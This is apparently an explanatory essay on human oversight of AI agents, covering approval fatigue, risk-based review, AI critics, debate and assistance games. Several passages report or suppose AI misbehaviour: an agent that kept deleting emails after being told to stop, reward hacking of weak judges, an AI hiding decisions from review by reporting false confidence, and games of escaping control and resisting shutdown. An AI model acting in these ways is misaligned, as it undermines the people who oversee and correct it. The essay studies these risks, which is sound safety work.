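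Next she approves or refuses the deletion. If she clicks "no", the agent may merge the records instead, with the same result for the patients. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that software distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If she clicks "yes" and ticks a box that tells the agent not to ask about deletions again, she can approve more than she intends.

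After a person approves an action, she needs to know that the agent is doing what she approved. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees approved an action, but the agent did something different from what the interviewee had understood. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recalls a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. No separate software blocked its actions until she agreed, so the only safeguard was her instruction. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if she gets the wrong evidence or becomes involved after the change that matters.

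### How often people refuse

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A careful reader would approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 were harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore tested whether people would refuse a request that nobody should approve. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

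Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default on several of its product's plans. The testers were not working on their own code, and programmers protecting their own work might well do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The artificial setting also does not easily explain the decline within a session, because the setting was equally artificial at the start.

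The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those it allowed. Adding a tester to the check would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A reviewer who read every request closely might refuse far more than 6, but few of these testers seem to have read that closely.

People did considerably better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven. Some of their approvals were hardly failures. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome.

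The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. Yan's had only 18 requests, each describing an action in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers read technical commands, sometimes dozens in a row. Both differences probably affected the results.

Yan also tested letting people set rules in advance. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions, or 40 per cent. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. In a third group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participants, and 53.9 per cent of unrequested actions were blocked. All three groups reported a high sense of control, which suggests that how much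 control overseers feel they have is a poor measure of how much they actually have.

Many developers who carefully review an AI agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 64 per cent of developers overall. Reviewing the code may not catch harmful actions, because reading secret files or running a destructive command may leave no trace in it. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could physically hurt someone, reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

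Many users eventually stop approving individual steps. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, which may be right. In the weapons debate's terms, these users have moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop". That works if they notice trouble in time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that they may not, since agents can work at superhuman speed and take actions that a kill switch can't reverse.

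### Why attention gives out

Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Engineers sensibly automate whatever a machine can do reliably, but this leaves the operator with only the hardest failures and little practice at handling them.

Automation can still reduce the number of errors that get through. Suppose a manual system makes 100 errors a year and its well-practised operator catches 90, so 10 get through. If an automated system makes two errors a year and its out-of-practice operator catches one, only one gets through. Bainbridge's irony weakens the case for relying on the operator, and this matters most when a single missed error could be catastrophic.

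One reason is that people lose situation awareness, psychologists' term for perceiving what is going on and understanding what it means. An official who draws up the list herself learns that the northern hospitals always report late. If she only approves finished lists, she may never find out, and will then take a sudden drop in northern patients as good news when the reports are just late.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect an official who is paying full attention. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. An official who sees Mrs Okafor ranked above Mr Lind may start by looking for reasons the ranking is right.

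Approval fatigue comes from repetition. A programmer in Salerno and colleagues' study complained of having to click something every 10 seconds, and another said there was no way to go through all the requests. A third of the survey respondents admitted they had become less careful over time. Supervising agents is tiring even though it looks passive. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83 per cent of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. Fewer requests would reduce fatigue but not anchoring.

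Loss of skill is slower, and there is weaker evidence that it affects people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study at several medical centres that suggests endoscopists risk losing skill after working with AI. They also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. Observational studies struggle to rule out other causes, and brain connectivity doesn't measure whether someone can spot a bad essay. Still, unused skills generally fade, and nobody has offered a good reason why supervising agents should be an exception.

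Mitchell and colleagues also worry that training could make reviewers less careful. Developers may count a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired people approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will produce summaries that are more confident and easier to skim, and reviewers will check them even less carefully. This can happen without bad intent. Mitchell and colleagues are arguing from incentives, though, and don't report a case in which it has happened.

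### What one reviewer can check

Even an official who never tired might not have time to check every step. Suppose the ministry's agents take 600 consequential steps an hour and she needs two minutes to check one properly. She can check 30 an hour, or 5 per cent. If she picks them at random and catches 80 per cent of the errors in them, she will catch, on average, 4 per cent of all errors. Checking every step would take 20 reviewers working without a break.

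Checking only the riskiest steps would be better. Suppose a program ranks all 600 steps by risk, and the top 30 contain 60 per cent of the errors. The official would then catch 48 per cent of all errors without working any harder. The table shows how much this depends on her attention and on the accuracy of the ranking. The numbers are invented, except for the tired reviewer's catch rate, which is the same as that of Anthropic's testers.

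| How the official picks 30 steps | Errors that reach her | Errors she notices among these | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| By risk | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| By risk, but she is tired | 60% | 13.6% | about 8% |
| By risk, for a kind of error the ranking misses | 0% | 80% | 0% |

The official may respond to the workload by spending less time on each step. Yan's participants who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace she could get through 450 steps an hour, and the ministry could report that a human had reviewed 75 per cent of the AI's steps.

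The last row of the table is the most worrying. A ranking helps only if the program correctly identifies what makes a step dangerous, and programs sometimes fail to. Yan built a program that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences and tested it with simulated users who had banned one type of action. It failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools of the banned type. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this only to 11 per cent, because the program had assigned high confidence to some of its mistakes.

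Whoever designs the ranking also decides what counts as a risk. Deletions and payments are easy to flag, but the official is also there to notice unfairness, which can occur in steps that each look harmless. For example, if the agent gives slightly too little priority to patients whose notes are in a second language, none of those steps may reach the top 30.

She could guard against this by choosing 6 of her 30 steps at random. Suppose 1 per cent of steps contain an error, which makes six errors an hour, and about 2.4 of them fall outside the top 30. Her random checks would then find one of these lower-ranked errors roughly every 50 hours. They would eventually reveal a serious flaw in the ranking, but many patients might have lost their places by then.

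The 80 per cent is also optimistic if the agent knows more than she does, because she can catch an error only if she can recognise it, with or without another AI's help.

### What the law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, to protect against risks that technical safeguards can't remove. An agent that decides which patients get a scarce drug would very probably count as high-risk, while one that tidies a programmer's files usually wouldn't. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the article, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output and stay alert to automation bias, as well as intervene and override the system.

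Most of these are abilities, and the experiments above show that people often don't use the abilities they have. All 1,053 of Anthropic's testers could have refused the dangerous command, but 910 approved it. A ministry could give its official every power on the list, and the official could still approve a dangerous action.

The duty to stay alert to automation bias addresses the problem more directly, but awareness alone may not help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, either of which might lead people both to hear of more incidents and to approve more carelessly.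 Knowing about incidents is different from knowing about one's own biases, but the finding suggests that warning people about automation bias won't be enough.

### Slowing people down and showing them more

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies that try to change the conditions in which people review. Some deliberately make approval take more effort. The official might have to rank ten patients herself before seeing the agent's list, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before approving it. Her own written ranking would counter anchoring and leave a record of whether her judgement was independent.

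Some experimental evidence supports this kind of friction. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance. Users may also like such systems less. The study concerned AI advice on decisions, and it is unclear how well the method would work at 600 requests an hour, when people could easily start clicking through the questions without thinking.

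Better interfaces would show the official what an action does. She would see which records will disappear instead of a command, and related changes would be grouped so that she could judge them together. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what has changed) were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. This is a correlation, and careful people may be more inclined to look at diffs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to help people find where an agent went wrong.

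Organisations could also require reviewers to take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. The research that Mitchell and colleagues cite for breaks and rotation comes from studies of vigilance and older automated systems, so it supports the principle but doesn't show how much these measures would help people who oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when an action goes ahead. Programmers who use coding agents routinely lack this separation, because the person who approves the command also wants the job finished.

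Training people to oversee AI is the least tested remedy. Xie and Cullen want schools, professional courses and adult education to teach oversight as a skill, which they argue would outlast any particular technology. Their case is theoretical so far. Education might improve people's judgement, but it can't give the official more time.

Organisations can at least test whether their reviewers are paying attention. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A ministry could likewise add false entries to the patient list and send reviewers who miss several for a break or retraining. Anthropic's experiment was in effect such a test. These tests detect lapses but don't fix them, though most of the other remedies would be hard to evaluate without them.

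### A framework for diagnosing failure

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an overseer who approves everything doesn't count as effective. To monitor an AI effectively, an overseer must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene effectively, she must be in a position to act and have an action available that would reduce the risk.

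These conditions help identify why human approval failed in a particular case. The official with the 212 records lacked information, and vigilance could not have made up for that. Anthropic's testers had a clearly dangerous command on the screen, so getting fewer requests would probably have helped them more than extra information.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight among people who work at different speeds. The official checks individual decisions in real time, engineers look for patterns over days or weeks, and compliance officers enforce the rules. The engineers might discover the bias against patients whose notes are in a second language, which no one could have seen from a single step. By then, some of those patients would have gone without the drug.

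Gaube and colleagues tried out a template based on the framework in four areas: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the work to the other. The trials showed that the template was usable and could reveal problems, but did not measure whether oversight designed this way prevents more harm. The team also accepts that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact.

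### Asking about plans

People may do better if agents ask them about larger decisions. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often than individual actions, but users are also well placed to judge whether a plan is what they wanted.

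Other evidence fits this explanation. When developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave reasons for interrupting an agent, the most common, mentioned by 65 per cent, was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites studies of three systems in which agents did better with a person in the loop than on their own, and notes that people can contribute context and preferences as well as fix errors. People seem to be more useful for saying what they want than for spotting a dangerous command among hundreds of safe ones. If so, the ministry's official should spend her mornings deciding how to ration the drug and what the agent must never do to a patient's record.

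Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found them already working somewhat like this. The developers set limits in advance and planned jointly with the agent, as well as watching it work and reviewing the results. But a plan covers many steps that the person who approves it will never see. According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers in that study tended to treat the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. The plan for Monday's list might have read "clean the register, rank the patients, draft the orders". The official would have had no reason to reject it, and she wouldn't have learned that cleaning the register meant deleting 212 records, including some patients' only records.

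## Can AI help people judge work they could not judge alone?

The official who approved "clean the register" might have refused if a second AI had checked the agent's work and shown her two patients whom the agent had mistaken for one. Researchers call it amplified oversight when AI helps people judge AI work that they could not judge well alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that the older name, scalable oversight, can also mean overseeing a very large number of outputs.

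The same difficulty arises when developers train a model on people's ratings, because raters may reward an answer that only looks right. Most proposals for helping raters have an AI criticise the work, have two AIs argue about it, or split the question into parts small enough to check.

### AI critics

A critic is an AI that looks for faults in another AI's work. A person then reads the criticism and judges the work. The method assumes that faults are easier to confirm than to find. The official would probably never have spotted the two patients among thousands of records, but once a critic points them out, she can compare their addresses in a minute.

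Critics can also be wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when criticism helps, using a weaker AI as the judge instead of a person. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge on how well it recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two.

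In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so a busy official would need to read only one. But she would still have to check the critic's claims, and people do that poorly after approving fifty requests.

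There is also less evidence that people working with an AI critic do better than the critic alone. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, a 2024 system that outperformed individual people at finding faults, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers before a judge who may know far less than either. Each gains only by winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, and the judge only has to follow their disagreement to a point she can check. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers debate more promising than training a model on weak supervision and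 trusting it to generalise well, mainly because of debate's theoretical properties.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result with human judges. Participants chose between two statements on a little-known scientific or technological subject, read a debate between two copies of the same AI, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers had balanced the participants so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. When a single AI argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy hardly changed (51.3 to 48.8 per cent).

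Combining several judges' votes, weighted by each judge's confidence, worked better still, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. This is progress, but a single judge who read a debate still chose the wrong one of two possible answers more than 40 per cent of the time.

In a study by Jain and colleagues, however, raters who saw two AI fact-checks, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't, did no better than raters without help. The AI had not been trained to argue both sides, and the raters had so much to read that many may have ignored the fact-checks.

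Debate can also supply the reward in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell, which is known as reward hacking. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, 4.7 points more than training without a critic, and debate closed about 45 per cent of that gap.

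It did so only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated fault. No people took part in the experiment, and a human judge would have her own weaknesses for the critic to find.

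### Splitting the question into parts

Christiano, with Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, also proposed iterated amplification in 2018. A person splits a question that is too hard for her into smaller ones, has copies of a modest AI answer them, and combines the answers. Together they can handle more than she could alone. Engineers then train a new AI to imitate what this team produces. The new AI replaces the old assistants, and the person takes on harder questions. If each round preserves her judgement, the final AI could be far more capable than she is and still reason in ways she would endorse.

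The method requires people to split tasks safely, which is hard for complex tasks, according to *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025). The parts must also be easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that some parts will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how much weight a particular experiment deserves. Splitting is still useful if people judge each part more reliably than they would judge the whole, but nobody knows how far that holds for difficult research.

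Jain and colleagues list iterated amplification among the methods that nobody has yet evaluated on realistic tasks. The nearest recent experiment tests only one step of it, splitting a question into smaller parts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took 191 questions on which an AI was unsure. The AI divided each question into about nine parts, answered the parts it was confident about and left the other fifth to people. Human accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on a test of expert academic knowledge, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions. Each figure is based on a few dozen questions at most, so the sizes of these changes are unreliable.

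Splitting did not help at all with detecting deception, because the AI split the task into the wrong questions. Given a conversation about gardening, it produced questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The ministry could have the same trouble with its 212 records. If the questions are "do the names match?" and "do the birth dates match?", the official can answer both correctly without anyone asking whether the records describe one patient or two. In Christiano's scheme, a person does the splitting, which might avoid this problem, but only while she understands the task well enough to know what to ask.

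### Checking 1,918 sentences

The study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind is the clearest case of people improving on an AI that was better than they were. It used 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and these labels served as the answer key. An AI with a search engine judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly. Individual raters, recruited online without special training, judged 75.1 per cent correctly, and the majority vote of several raters was correct on 80.6 per cent.

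The AI checked each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict, so 0.5 meant an even split. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the other 1,638.

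People got about 200 of the 280 right and the AI about 169, a gain of some 30 sentences. Out of 1,918, that is 1.6 percentage points. In general,

combined accuracy = A + s × (h − a)

where A is the AI's accuracy on everything, s is the share of cases that go to people, and h and a are the people's and the AI's accuracy on that share. Here s is 280/1,918, or 14.6 per cent, so the result is 87.7 + 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 89.3 per cent.

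The researchers then showed raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. The accuracy of the majority vote on the 280 sentences rose to 84.5 per cent. The formula gives 87.7 + 0.146 × (84.5 − 60.5), or 91.2 per cent. The reported figure is 91.3, and the difference is due to rounding.

Both gains may be slightly overstated. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, although a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI. And they let people who had taken part before join the evidence experiment, so practice probably explains some of the second gain.

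### Why the verdict did harm

Other raters saw more of the AI's output. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences, which is lower than the accuracy of a majority vote. The figure marked "about" is calculated from the other two in its row.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
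| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The AI's verdict helped raters most when it was correct and hurt them most when it was wrong. A rater who sees a reasoned conclusion can save work by accepting it, and automation bias makes her more likely to do so. If she sees a quotation from a web page, she still has to decide what it proves, and the quotation may be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. The problem was worse because the selected sentences were the ones on which the AI was least reliable, and its verdicts on them were wrong two times in five. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy did not reduce their reliance on the verdicts.

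In a later round, individual raters without help scored 82.7 per cent on the full set, up from 75.1, and the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, probably because the raters had learned to find good evidence themselves. Showing practised raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. The AI was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, so it had little to offer these raters unless they could tell which advice to ignore.

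### When people add accuracy

People raise the total in the formula only if h is greater than a, so they must do better than the AI on the cases they receive. It doesn't matter which of them is better overall. Someone must also be able to pick out those cases before knowing the answers, using the AI's confidence, the type of question or some other visible sign.

This applies to combining verdicts as well as to handing cases over. Suppose the ministry's AI and its official each decide whether two records are duplicates, and some rule combines their verdicts. Since only two verdicts are possible, the rule amounts to choosing whom to follow whenever they disagree. Following the official helps only if she is right in more than half of those cases. If they talk first and she changes her mind, this condition applies to her final verdict.

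The hard part is knowing when to trust people over the AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested people and AI models on 3,957 items, such as judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The tasks were chosen because AI still made many mistakes on them. Claude Sonnet, the best-known model in the comparison, scored 65.3 per cent, and the majority vote of three people scored 62.5 per cent. The people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7 per cent of items, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have scored 78.0 per cent.

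No method they tested came close. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and source of human judgement, the average result was 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two, even though the researchers picked the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the results. The earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points over AI alone, too little to distinguish from chance. On deception, the AI's confidence predicted its mistakes no better than random guessing.

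People who had AI assistance also made mistakes more like the AI's. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people without help correctly answered 36.7 per cent of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6 per cent when people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. An assistant can improve people's average score and still make them less useful as a check on its errors. The study's groups were not set up to prove cause and effect, but the pattern matches the fact-checking study.

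An AI makes a better partner if its confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people worked with AIs that each answered correctly 66 per cent of the time. Teams were more likely to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone if the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

### Human-AI teams and chess teams

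If the condition is right, teams should do better when their human members know more than the AI, because those people should also be better at telling when to overrule it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, teams did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations (a common scale for comparing different tasks) worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Teams did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

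In one of these experiments, people classifying pictures of birds scored 81 per cent alone, the AI scored 73 per cent, and people with the AI's advice scored 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone, the AI 73 per cent, and people with its advice 69 per cent. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the results probably differed because people who know birds can see when the AI has misidentified one, while people who can barely detect a fake review can't see when the AI has missed one.

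The meta-analysis supports the condition but doesn't test it directly, since it compares overall accuracy, while the condition concerns particular groups of cases. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. In the fact-checking study, the AI's confidence determined who decided, which avoided the loss.

Newer AI has not changed the average result much. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though such tasks may also differ in other ways.

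Chess has a longer record of people working with computers. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who soon began promoting "advanced chess", in which both players consult computers. In 2005 two amateurs using three computers won an open online tournament against opponents who included grandmasters with computers. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the programs to examine the right positions more deeply. Programs of that time were known to be weak at long-term planning in blocked positions, among other things, so a good player could recognise in advance when her own judgement was likely to be better than the program's.

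Later programs lost most of those weaknesses. The best now play far better than any human, and a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move and may consult programs, nearly all top-level games end in draws, so a person has little chance to show that she adds anything. Organisers have rarely matched teams of people and programs against programs alone in recent years, so nobody can say exactly when people stopped improving on the programs' play. People may remain useful for longer in decisions such as who gets a scarce drug, which lack the fixed rules of chess and a result that settles who was right.

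### If the AI is better on every group of cases

Suppose the AI becomes more accurate than people on every group of cases that anyone can pick out. People would still be right on some cases the AI gets wrong, but nobody could give them those cases without also giving them more cases that only the AI gets right. Accuracy would therefore be highest if the AI decided every case. A rule that kept the official in the loop would then put some patients in the wrong place on the list when the AI would have placed them correctly.

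People can still help because their mistakes differ from the AI's. Shi and colleagues found that two AI models from different companies tended to fail on the same items more often than people and either model did. If one AI checks another, both may miss the same error, and someone who finds a shared blind spot could exploit it. Random human checks, like those on the agent's lower-ranked steps, could reveal such a failure even if they lowered the average score. Jain and colleagues also expect people to keep a role in judging what people want, since people are by definition the authority on their own preferences.

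People also have to establish that the AI is better than they are. The fact-checking study could compare people with the AI only because trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct answers. Jain and colleagues warn that such answers will become harder to collect as AI overtakes the experts. The ministry might then read that its AI outperforms officials on every group of patients, when the only answers available for that comparison came from another AI.

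### Can a weaker judge still supervise?

A supervisor doesn't have to be as capable as the system she supervises. In the mathematics experiment, the judge solved only about two thirds of the problems itself, but with a critic's help it kept a stronger model reasonably honest. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the model learned to fool it sooner, though an extra round of debate made up for this. It remains unclear how large the gap between supervisor and system can become.

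In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this with games between a "guard" and a stronger AI that tries to defeat oversight. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. A player whose score in a game is 400 points higher should win about ten times for every loss. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against an AI whose general ability was 400 points above the guard's.

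The estimated success rates for oversight were 13.5 per cent in Mafia, a party game of hidden identities; 10.0 per cent in finding a hidden flaw in computer code; and 9.4 per cent in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its company's control. The rate for debate was 51.7 per cent, but a judge guessing at random would score 50. These are projections from simple games with 2025-era models, so the general decline in success as the gap widened matters more than the exact numbers.

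These estimates already allow for supervision in stages, in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The gap in ability at each stage is smaller, but every stage has to succeed. Three stages that each work 90 per cent of the time succeed together 73 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra stages help when greater general ability improves the guards more than their opponents, as it did in debate. In the code game, it helped the opponents more, mainly because stronger models were better at writing a flaw that worked at all.

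All of the guards were AI models. A person could be the guard at the bottom of such a chain, but her judgement would reach the top only through the models in between. She would not improve much as new generations of models became more capable, so the chain would have to grow longer or the gaps in capability between its links would have to widen.

People can catch errors only in the cases that reach them, as with the ranking of an agent's steps by risk. In the fact-checking study, the AI's confidence determined which 280 sentences people judged, and this worked because its confidence was fairly accurate. But an AI could deliberately keep people from checking certain decisions by reporting high confidence in them. The official would still receive a list of uncertain cases every Monday, and she could judge all of them well without learning that the most important ones were missing.

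## Can an AI be given a reason to seek human judgement?

The official could worry less about an AI choosing which decisions she sees if showing her the important ones served the AI's own objective. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes building AI systems that aim to satisfy people's preferences but start out unsure what those preferences are. What people say and do is then evidence about the AI's own goal, so it has a reason to consult them. Russell's AI would therefore have a goal, unlike the predictor LawZero wants to build.

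Stuart Russell is responding to a problem with fixed goals, which he sums up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

### The assistance game

Researchers study Russell's proposal as an assistance game. A person and an AI act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on how well things turn out by standards that only the person knows. The AI starts with a probability for each set of standards she might have and revises these probabilities as it observes her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an early formal treatment, notes that the shared reward encourages the person to teach and the AI to learn, although nobody programs either behaviour.

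In the definition used by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, the person and the AI try to maximise

J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, h_t, r_t; θ) ]

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, h_t is the person's action and r_t is the AI's. The symbol θ stands for the person's preferences, and R is the reward for a step given those preferences. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is an average over everything uncertain, including θ. The person can base her actions on θ, but the AI can use only what it has observed.

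For the ministry, θ might describe how much the officials value treating the sickest patients compared with giving everyone a chance. If an official moves a patient up the list, that correction is evidence about θ, and the agent should rank similar patients differently next time.

In an assistance game, unlike in training on people's ratings, the AI gets no reward for fooling the official into approving a bad list, because its reward depends on what she wants rather than what she approves.

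### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, and U may be negative. It can act without giving her a chance to stop it, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by telling her its plan and letting her either allow the action or switch the robot off.

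A faultless person allows the action only when U is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The better of acting and stopping is worth max(E[U], 0). Deferring is never worth less, because the person decides knowing U, while the robot would have to decide using its average estimate of U. Deferring is worth strictly more whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot defers, the person allows the action when U is +10 and blocks it when U is −10, so deferring has an expected value of 6.

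The robot lets itself be switched off because the person's refusal is evidence that the action was bad. Being stopped by a lightning strike would give it no such evidence. If the person's choice were unrelated to U, deferring could never be better than both acting and stopping.

### A person who makes mistakes

Suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability e. Deferring is then worth 6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e, or 6 − 10e, which exceeds the value of acting, 2, only if e is below 0.4. If the robot becomes 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so deferring is better only if e is below 0.05.

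| Robot's confidence that acting is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Deferring wins if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% of the time |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% of the time |

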